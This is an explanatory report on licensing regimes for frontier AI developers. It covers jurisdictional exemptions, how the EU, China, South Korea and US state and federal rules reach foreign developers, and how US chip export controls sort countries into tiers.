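# Jurisdictional exemptions in licensing regimes for frontier AI developers

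## What is a licence for AI developers, and what is a jurisdictional exemption?

A licensing regime for frontier AI requires a company to get permission from a public authority before it trains or releases an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A company that trains such models is a frontier developer. A jurisdictional exemption excuses a company from the licensing requirement, or eases the licence's terms, because of the country to which the company, its owner or its customer belongs. Governments may create an exemption because they trust an ally's regulator, want to spare their own industry the cost, or see no practical way to enforce the requirement against a foreign company.

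No country is known to have a full statutory licence for developing frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act and some US state laws impose duties on developers but don't require them to get permission before training. The US Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, and policy relied mainly on executive orders and industry pledges. President Trump and six technology executives signed an AI accord that September, but it is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (December 2026).

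### Permission, notice and the power to stop

A licence is permission that a firm must obtain from a public authority before it may train, release, sell or export something. Registration is a lighter duty, which requires the firm to notify an authority and supply information but lets it proceed without waiting for an answer. If the authority does nothing, the firm can therefore release its model under registration but not under licensing.

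Some proposals would let the government stop a model, but this is not a licence either, because the developer can sell the model unless the government acts. A draft bill that the developer Anthropic circulated among US lawmakers in October 2026 works this way. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. It could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

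Labels are a poor guide to who needs a licence. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous germs and toxins, tells people who hold them to "register", but it also imposes security assessments and inspections. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which set out the licensing idea in the most detail at the time, lists the program among the precedents for requiring approval during development. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would license the independent organisations that assess the biggest developers, not the developers themselves. The developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.

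An export licence is permission to send a controlled item or technology abroad, or in some cases to give a foreign national access to it. Requiring one can also restrict what people do in their own country. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the case of Bernstein, a researcher who wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as an academic project when US law listed encryption software among munitions. Bernstein argued that the licence requirement prevented him from teaching the algorithm, discussing it at conferences or publishing it, and in 1996 a district court agreed that this restrained his speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so it remains unsettled how far the US government may license the publication of software. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, raise the same difficulty because posting them online exports them to everybody.

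In June 2026, US export controls briefly had much the same effect as a licence for a frontier AI model. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June because of the controls and restored it on 1 July, after the government had lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* This was an executive practice that Congress had not designed as a licence for AI.

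### A licence to train and a licence to release

Anderljung and colleagues distinguish two points at which a government could require a licence. A deployment licence covers wide release and resembles the rule that companies may sell a medicine only after proper testing. A development licence covers earlier work, including the training run.

They argue for a development licence because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Thieves can steal the weights, or an insider can leak them. Developers also use new models internally and try them on paid testers, and they may never intend to sell some models. A development licence could therefore require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. The nearest everyday parallel is experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States before anyone may test them.

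The paper described licensing as suitable only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Several of its authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would themselves have needed licences. A footnote adds that a government could license either the activity or the entity. The choice matters for exemptions because exempting a company also exempts every model it later builds.

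*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes how the two permissions might work, using the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types as a model. Under this proposal, a developer planning a training run above a large threshold of computation first applies for a Training Authorization, which fixes the timetable, the expected growth in capability and the security measures. During the monitored training run, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. If the results satisfy the regulator, it issues a "deployment card" with the conditions of legal use. Mark and Scher further divide release into publishing the weights and selling access over the internet while keeping the weights private.

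A country can inspect a training run only if the run takes place in its territory or the developer cooperates, but it can forbid sales to its own residents wherever the model was trained. So a government that wants to regulate training abroad has to make meeting its training rules a condition of release at home.

### The proposals of 2023 and what followed

Licensing of AI developers entered American politics on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed it to a Senate committee. He called for a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of firms that broke safety standards, as Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that week. His proposal based the licence requirement on capabilities and did not mention the developer's country.

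In September 2023 two members of that committee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework for a law. The text from Blumenthal's office calls for a "licensing regime" under an independent oversight body, covering sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Although the text says companies should have to "register", the conditions attached (risk management, testing before release, incident reporting, audits of companies seeking licences) make sense only if the body can refuse an application. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the plan, read it the same way. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* describes a system in which companies would have to apply for and receive permission.

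Altman did not hold to his proposal. Fortune (2025) described his Senate testimony of May 2025 as "worlds away" from that of 2023. The senators went ahead and introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. To release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) in US interstate or foreign commerce, a developer would have to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The fine for violations would start at $1 million a day. The bill comes close to a release licence, but a developer would not need a good test result to release the model. A year later, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

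### Five facts on which a rule can turn

Every licence needs a test of whom it covers. When several countries are involved, the test can depend on any of five facts, and each fact can point to a different country. For example, the parent company of an invented firm, Tarn, has its head office in country A. The subsidiary that employs the engineers and signs the contracts is registered in country D. It trains its models in a rented data centre in country B and sells access to customers in country C. One user in C is a citizen of country E.

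| Fact | Tarn's country | Who needs a licence under such a rule | What Tarn could do to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the firm is established | D | Companies registered in D, wherever they train or sell | Register a new subsidiary elsewhere |
| Where its ultimate parent is based (a headquarters test) | A | Groups run from A, including their foreign subsidiaries | Move the head office or sell the subsidiary |
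| Where training takes place | B | Anyone who trains in B | Rent computers in another country |
| Where the model is offered (a market-access rule) | C | Anyone who serves customers in C | Give up those customers |
| The nationality of the user | E | Anyone who gives citizens of E access | Check identities and turn those users away |

The last column matters most for exemptions, since a firm that can easily change the fact can easily acquire the exemption. Setting up a new subsidiary takes little more than paperwork. Renting computers elsewhere is harder when chips are scarce, but if B alone licenses training, some developers will do it and B will lose part of the benefit it hoped for, a loss known as leakage. Tarn would lose its revenue in C by leaving, so a market-access rule is the hardest to avoid for a firm that depends on sales. Such a rule constrains the maker of an open-weight model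 much less, because anybody can download the model's weights.

Actual bills combine the facts. If C were the United States, the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover Tarn because it has American customers, wherever its owners live. The FRONTIER Act also starts from commerce, but considers ownership only to measure size. Its publication and audit duties apply to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Tarn therefore could not avoid these duties by keeping its subsidiary small. It might still avoid them because the bill counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce". Money that the parent in A pays to suppliers in A arguably falls outside those words. If so, a foreign group could count as smaller under the bill than a domestic group of the same size.

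### Kinds of exemption

Suppose C requires a licence for releasing frontier models. The simplest exemption is an unconditional country list: C names A, and firms from A may sell without a licence. C must still choose which of the five facts determines where a firm is from. Tarn is exempt if C uses headquarters, but must apply if C uses place of registration, because it is registered in D. Using place of registration would also let a company with owners in a hostile country gain the exemption by setting up a subsidiary in A.

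C may instead attach conditions to the list. Tarn might stay exempt only while it keeps its weights secure and reports incidents, or only while A maintains its own safety rules. The conditions give C something to enforce and a reason to take A off the list. C must also check compliance, which uses up some of the effort the exemption was supposed to save.

Recognition means that a country accepts another country's licence or supervision in place of its own. In this case, the regulator in A has examined Tarn, and C relies on the result. A country list does not guarantee that any regulator has examined Tarn, because C could list A even if A licenses nothing. So few frontier AI licences exist that countries currently have almost none to recognise.

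Relief for domestic firms works in the other direction. C requires a licence from everyone but gives its own developers lower fees, quicker decisions or softer terms. Such relief can begin without any intent to favour domestic firms. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to help smaller organisations with the cost of compliance, and Salvador lists keeping the regulatory burden low enough to preserve American innovation among the main challenges for his scheme. A measure to help small firms becomes a preference by nationality if only C's own companies qualify.

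Finally, a foreign firm can be exempt by omission, because the law never covered it. Suppose A requires a licence only for training within its borders, and B requires one only for companies with a parent in B. Tarn's run then needs no licence in either country, although neither legislature wrote an exemption and perhaps neither noticed the gap. Omission is easy to overlook because a reader who searches a statute for a list of favoured countries will not find it.

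### Inward and outward rules

An inward rule determines who may serve a country's own market, while an outward rule determines who abroad may receive its models and chips. Licensing proposals combined the two from the start. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework pairs a licensing regime with export controls on models and hardware for "China, Russia, and other adversary nations". In a statement that Anderljung and colleagues quote, Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, likewise wanted both a licensing regime and a government able to stop the most capable systems from being shared freely around the world.

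Exemptions from inward and outward rules require different kinds of trust. When C exempts A's developers from an inward rule, their models reach C's public without C's inspection, so C is trusting A to have made sure the models are safe. C's own developers may also complain that they pay for a licence while their competitors do not. When C exempts A from an outward rule, A's companies receive C's chips or weights without a case-by-case check, so C is trusting A to guard them against theft and not to pass them on. A country can deserve one kind of trust without the other. For example, a close military ally with strict customs officers and no AI regulator would be a reasonable destination for chips, but C would have little basis for waiving a safety licence for its developers. Using a single list of friendly countries for both exemptions would ignore this difference.

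Rules can also differ in whom they cover by default. An inward licence of the sort Altman described covers everyone, so the law has to state any exemption for a favoured country. An outward rule against named adversaries exempts every country not on its list, without anyone having judged those countries trustworthy.

Most real cases come from registration and export law, because governments have legislated there. On the inward side, the rules are largely duties to notify, publish and report, as in the EU AI Act. On the outward side, governments require permission in advance, above all for chips, and have sometimes listed the favoured countries by name, as in the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The next legislation may also come on the outward side. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected in November that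 Congress might restrict chip exports before its session ended, and that bills on frontier models would fall to the next Congress.

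## Which foreign developers do current AI laws cover, and which do they leave out?

None of the frontier AI laws of the European Union, China, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois exempts developers from particular countries. Most are market-access rules, which cover any developer that serves customers in the territory. A foreign developer may still fall outside them, or have far fewer obligations, if it is below a threshold for computation or revenue or if it gave its model away. These tests aren't based on nationality, but they can leave out more developers from some countries than from others. The main rules that depend on nationality are China's limits on foreign investment and American restrictions on Chinese models, and both disadvantage foreign firms.

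### The European Union

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which is already in force, applies to every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Article 2). A general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Firms that supply a model free of charge also count as providers.

The Act goes further for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. It covers a company abroad if someone uses its system's output in the EU. For example, if a bank in Lyon hires a Toronto firm to assess loan applicants using an AI system the firm runs in Canada, the Act applies to the firm because the bank uses the results in France. The output clause applies only to systems, so it does not cover the developer of the underlying model.

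Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company of any nationality could therefore train a model in a data centre in Marseille, sell it only in Japan and have no obligations under the Act's rules for models. A regime that required a licence for development would cover that training run.

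Article 2(4) is the closest the Act comes to a jurisdictional exemption. It exempts foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI systems under agreements with the EU or its member states on law enforcement and judicial cooperation, provided that the foreign country or organisation adequately safeguards fundamental rights. EU lawmakers were therefore willing to make an exemption depend on another country's standards, but they limited it to public bodies, so a foreign AI company could not qualify.

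The EU Artificial Intelligence Act gives foreign developers one duty that European developers don't have. Under Article 54, they must appoint a representative in the Union before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the developer has met its obligations, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and supplies it on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why.

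Developers of open-weight models are exempt from this requirement if their licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text from July 2026, also exempts them from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Neither exemption applies if the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

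The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that used less if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's guidelines use a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as an indicator that a model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). None of these thresholds depends on revenue.

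The computation threshold can determine whether a Chinese open-weight developer keeps its exemptions. DeepSeek, one such developer, reported in 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This amount of computation is a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American state laws. A model trained with this much keeps the EU exemptions if its licence is free enough, unless the Commission designates it. Newer models may have used far more computation, but a developer that trains efficiently, perhaps because export controls limit its supply of chips, can build a strong model and stay below the thresholds.

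If a foreign developer of open weights ignores the Act, the developer's duties don't automatically pass to the European company that distributes the model. The Act does impose duties on importers and distributors, but the law firm Freshfields points out that these roles exist only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines partly close this gap. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution but another company builds the model into a system for the EU market, that company counts as the model's provider. The Chinese developer Tencent excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea in its licences for several Hunyuan models.

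### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 2, they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public there, so a Chinese company that sells its model only abroad needs no approval under the Measures.

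Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This is formally a registration, but in administrative practice regulators test the model before they accept the filing, and providers wait for acceptance before they open the service to the public. The procedure therefore works much like a release licence, although the Measures don't describe it as one.

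Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, have other agencies block a service from abroad that does not comply with Chinese rules. Article 23 requires foreign investment in generative AI services to follow the law on foreign investment. This is an obstacle because Chinese telecommunications rules generally cap foreign ownership of internet information services at 50%. A foreign developer entering the market must meet the same content and security rules as a Chinese one and usually needs a Chinese partner.

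By the end of March 2025, China's regulator had accepted 346 services, according to its published count. Its list did not include the models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Their absence doesn't prove that the regulator would refuse them, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China and may never have applied.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users. It exempts AI used only for defence or national security, but it does not exempt any group of foreign companies.

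South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a foreign company with no address or office in the country to appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of the size thresholds in the enforcement decree. These are 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in total annual revenue, 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) in revenue from AI services, or a daily average of one million South Korean users. The threshold for AI revenue is low enough to cover almost any commercial developer of frontier models, but a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing could stay below all three. The Act's additional safety duties for the most powerful models begin at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.

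### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have enacted laws on frontier developers, and all three use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The laws differ in how they define a developer's connection to the state.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as "a person" who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no clause on where that person must be based, where the training must take place or where the users must live. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that SB 53 and similar laws in two other states apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, and so to every major frontier developer in the world. This reading is reasonable, but for California it rests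 on the absence of any stated limit. A foreign developer could contest it because courts generally presume that state laws don't govern conduct outside the state.

New York and Illinois do specify what connection to the state brings a developer within scope. New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A developer that trains a model in New York and sells it only elsewhere therefore falls under the Act, whereas one that trains a model in Marseille and sells it only outside the EU would escape the EU's rules. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that where a company is headquartered does not by itself decide whether the Act applies. Illinois's SB 315 also covers a developer that develops,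 deploys or operates a model even partly in the state, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

Illinois goes furthest by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the requirements for state disclosures and whistleblower protection begin in January 2027, and those for safety frameworks and audits begin in January 2028.

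New York is the state with a register for large developers, who must sign up by 1 January 2027 through a portal that the state opened in November, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. They must renew their statement at least every two years and whenever the company's ownership changes, Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports. They also pay assessments, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The scheme registers developers but does not license them. The RAISE Act treats foreign and American owners alike, but New York could use the register for a headquarters test if a future law required one, because the test would depend on the same ownership information.

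New York exempts qualifying academic research by accredited colleges and universities in the state, according to National Law Review. A university in Toronto that trained a frontier model and deployed it in New York would not qualify for this exemption. The EU's exclusion for scientific research has no such geographical limit.

The second provision, in SB 53, lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules on incident reporting that are at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that follows the designated rules counts as complying with the state's reporting duty, and the office must withdraw the designation if the rules no longer meet that standard. The provision refers only to federal laws, regulations and guidance, so a European developer that already reports incidents to the EU's AI Office must report them again to California, however similar the two sets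 of rules are.

The state laws place the obligations for an open-weight model on the company that trained it. Publishing the weights counts as deployment under SB 53, which defines the term as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms that only host, use or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. If a Chinese developer publishes its weights and a New York company sells access to the model, the RAISE Act imposes duties on the Chinese developer but not on the New York company, even though the New York company is the one within the state's reach.

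### The exemption for revenue below $500 million

All three states reserve their heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York adopted this threshold in a March 2026 amendment that brought its law closer to California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Smaller developers are still covered by the law, but the threshold exempts them from most of its requirements.

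SB 53 requires much less of developers below the threshold than of large developers. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer below the threshold must publish its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must also report serious incidents within 15 days, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. It doesn't have to publish any assessment of the model's dangers. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments and their results, and report to the state every three months on risks from models it uses internally. SB 53's civil fines apply only to large developers.

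SB 53's revenue test counts the revenue of the developer "together with its affiliates", meaning any company that controls it, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same method in Illinois. SB 53 sets no geographical limit on the revenue. The Chinese company Alibaba earns many billions of dollars from online shopping, so it would meet the revenue threshold even if its AI division earned nothing in California. DeepSeek would probably have to include the revenue of High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that shares its founder.

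The rules are looser for an independent developer. For example, a French company might train a frontier model with investors' money and earn $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027. It would owe California only the lighter duties until January 2028, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. Its model may already be as capable as those of its American competitors. An American start-up would get the same relief, so the rule does not formally discriminate against either country's companies, but its effect depends on where the companies with high revenue are.

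Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A company with few customers can train a very capable model if investors pay for the computation, and a company that gives away its model's weights may earn little from them. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If they are right, the computation threshold will exclude fewer developers, and coverage will more often depend on revenue.

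### The federal bills

The federal model review that the White House set up in June 2026 is voluntary, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Two proposals from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would change which foreign developers have to comply.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a discussion draft from June 2026. According to AI Central's *Free to Build*, it would impose a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people deploy AI systems. The draft's binding federal duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

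Together, these provisions could free a smaller developer from both levels of regulation. The French company in the example would earn too little for the federal duties to apply, and states could no longer impose development duties on it. It would still have to follow state rules on deployment, but the boundary between development and deployment is unclear. A requirement to publish a report on a model before its release, for example, concerns both how the developer built the model and how the public uses it. SB 53 would stop applying in any case, because one of its clauses withdraws it wherever federal law overrides it.

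The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July 2026, sets a much lower revenue threshold than the state laws and includes a test of spending on AI. A well-funded developer with little revenue could therefore qualify as large under this bill but not under the state laws. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, reports that the bill uses 10²⁶ FLOP as its computation threshold and lets the Commerce Department adjust the thresholds by rule. The department could then cover more or fewer foreign developers without a new vote in Congress.

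The federal bill's spending test may be less strict for foreign developers than California's revenue test, because it arguably excludes what a group spends in its home country. California's test does not exclude home-country revenue. A large Chinese group could therefore have all of the duties in California and few or none under the federal bill for the same model.

### American measures against Chinese models

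US measures that single out Chinese developers are mostly executive decisions about security, and they don't require the developers to register or publish anything.

The first group of orders restricts government staff. After DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, the US Navy and NASA told their employees not to use it, and the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state devices. These orders in effect apply a headquarters test to one company, but private citizens and businesses remain free to use the model.

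A second group would affect private companies, but it was still under discussion in July 2026. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios, lists three options that officials had explored since 2025:

- putting Chinese AI developers on a sanctions list
- issuing security warnings about their models
- using an executive order to impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host them

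The Commerce Department reportedly drafted rules on Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2025, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them. Supporters of restrictions regained influence after White House staff changes and the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. One source close to the government told Axios to expect procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure instead of a formal ban.

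The option aimed at hosts would fill the gap that the state laws leave. An American cloud company has offices, contracts and money in the United States, so the government can hold it responsible for a model whose developer stays in China. But this option can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". He also warned against frightening the largest cloud companies, because start-ups would then turn to less reputable hosts.

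Such measures may not improve safety much. The Decoder argues that they would do little to reduce the cybersecurity risks of open models and would protect the market position of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. American companies increasingly use Chinese models because they are cheaper and nearly as capable. A rule against Chinese models would also not cover a French or Emirati open-weight model with the same flaws.

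### Three developers compared

The table shows how the laws and bills would apply to three hypothetical developers. Each has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and none has an office in South Korea.

- The American developer has billions of dollars in revenue and sells access to its model online.
- The European developer is based in the EU, also sells access online and has $300 million in revenue, all from AI services.
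- The Chinese developer belongs to a group with billions of dollars in revenue. It publishes its weights under a free licence and offers no service of its own.

| Law or bill | Status | Large American developer | European developer below $500 million | Chinese developer that only publishes weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | All duties for systemic-risk models, plus an EU representative | The same duties, but no representative | The same duties as the American developer, because the open-source exemptions end at systemic risk |
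| China's 2023 Measures | In force | Assessment and filing if it serves the mainland public; investment limits also apply | Same as the American developer | Probably none for the weights alone; a company that offers the public a service based on them must file |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | Safety duties and a domestic representative | Safety duties and a domestic representative | Unclear whether free weights bring it under the Act |
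| California SB 53 | In force | Full duties | Basic report, incident reports and whistleblower rules | Full duties on paper, since publishing weights is deployment |
| New York RAISE Act | Register open; duties from January 2027 | Full duties and registration | Basic report and incident reports; no registration | Full duties and registration, if offering downloads to New Yorkers counts as deployment in the state |
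| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; duties begin in 2027 and 2028 | Full duties, including a yearly audit | Lighter duties and no audit | Full duties and an audit, if offering downloads there counts as deployment in the state |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Binding federal duties | None of the duties for large developers | Revenue is high enough, if the group's income counts |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending bill | Publication and audit duties | The same duties if it has spent $1 billion on AI in interstate or foreign commerce | Possibly none, because spending inside China may not count |

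## How have US chip rules treated allied, neutral and rival countries?

The United States has sorted countries for chip exports in two opposite ways. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence for exports to every country but exempted buyers in 18 named countries. The rule that replaced it in November 2026 requires no licence for most of the world, but does require one for certain destinations and for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to firms from rival countries. The Commerce Department never enforced the 2025 rule, so the rule is evidence of how officials design country tiers and how excluded countries react, but not of whether the tiers would have worked.

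Both rules license chip shipments, not AI developers. They matter to developers because training a frontier model usually takes thousands of advanced chips, most of them designed in the US.

### The headquarters test of 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences, has restricted advanced chips for China since 2022. At first a Chinese company could still order them through a foreign subsidiary. In late 2023, BIS began requiring a licence for any firm that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counts China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the 24 embargoed countries. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin therefore needs the same permission as its parent in Beijing.

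The test is still in force, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it applies wherever the subsidiary operates, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But since January 2026, BIS (2026) has reviewed some applications to sell Nvidia H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal as before.

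### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* five days before President Biden left office. Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of it. The rule required an export licence to send advanced AI chips to any country unless an exception applied.

The broadest exception, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), allowed unlimited chip imports by buyers in Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers also had to be headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company could not qualify by opening a subsidiary in Ireland.

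Countries that were neither on this list nor under an arms embargo formed a middle tier, which included Poland, India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Brazil. A buyer there could import chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Larger orders needed a licence and counted against a national quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its quota.

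TPP, or total processing performance, multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The national quota therefore came to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100 chips

For comparison, the developer xAI opened a single data centre with 100,000 H100s in 2024. The quota would also have covered fewer chips as chips improved. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the quota would have covered only about 22,000 of them. Every middle country had the same basic quota, including countries as different in size as India and Malta.

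Data-centre operators could avoid the quota by getting approval in advance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds of approval:

- A "universal" operator, from the United States or certain allied and partner countries, needed one approval to build data centres anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries.
- A "national" operator could come from any country without an arms embargo, but its approval covered only specified locations.

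Universal operators had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 listed countries, and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, more than Poland's whole basic quota. A national operator faced a separate limit, which rose to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. The quota thus mainly constrained buyers without approval, and a middle country could get far more chips by hosting an approved company.

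The last part of the rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose developer keeps them private, if training had used 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Many recipients from the listed countries were exempt. BIS also claimed authority over such weights when a company abroad had produced them with American chips. The rule did not cover open-weight models, closed models less powerful than the best open one, or access to a model over the internet.

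This was the closest US export regulations had come to licensing frontier models as a class. It would have controlled where the weights could go, but a developer in the United States could still have trained a model and sold access to it without permission.

### The case for the tiers

The Commerce Department presented the rule as a way to spread American AI under American security conditions. BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* describes the aim as "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". The reasoning was that countries with strong export controls could get chips freely, and other countries would have a reason to improve their controls and data-centre security.

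The worldwide requirement was also meant to limit leakage through countries that a narrower licence would not cover. Trade patterns partly support this argument. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Much of that growth came from data centres renting computing power to Chinese companies, a practice that appeared to be legal. Country quotas would have limited the growth whether the chips were for local use, rental or smuggling.

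Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 and asked the government to lower the amount that buyers in middle-tier countries could import without a licence, because smugglers could split large purchases into small orders. Besides this security argument, Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rule, which would have left its competitors in China with fewer chips.

### The case against, and the countries left out

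Nvidia objected on the day BIS released the rule, calling it a regulatory "morass" of more than 200 pages, drafted in secret. It argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Nvidia sells most of the chips concerned and stood to lose revenue. Microsoft's objection is harder to attribute to self-interest, since it could have applied for universal approval. It warned in February 2025 that customers in middle countries would doubt whether they could rely on American suppliers. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, were concerned that in the longer term, countries facing a limit might turn to Chinese technology as it improved.

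The objection was weaker in early 2025 than it would be later, because China could not yet make enough advanced chips for itself. A middle country that wanted 50,000 of them had no other supplier. But governments plan data centres years ahead, and a quota gives them a reason to help a second supplier grow.

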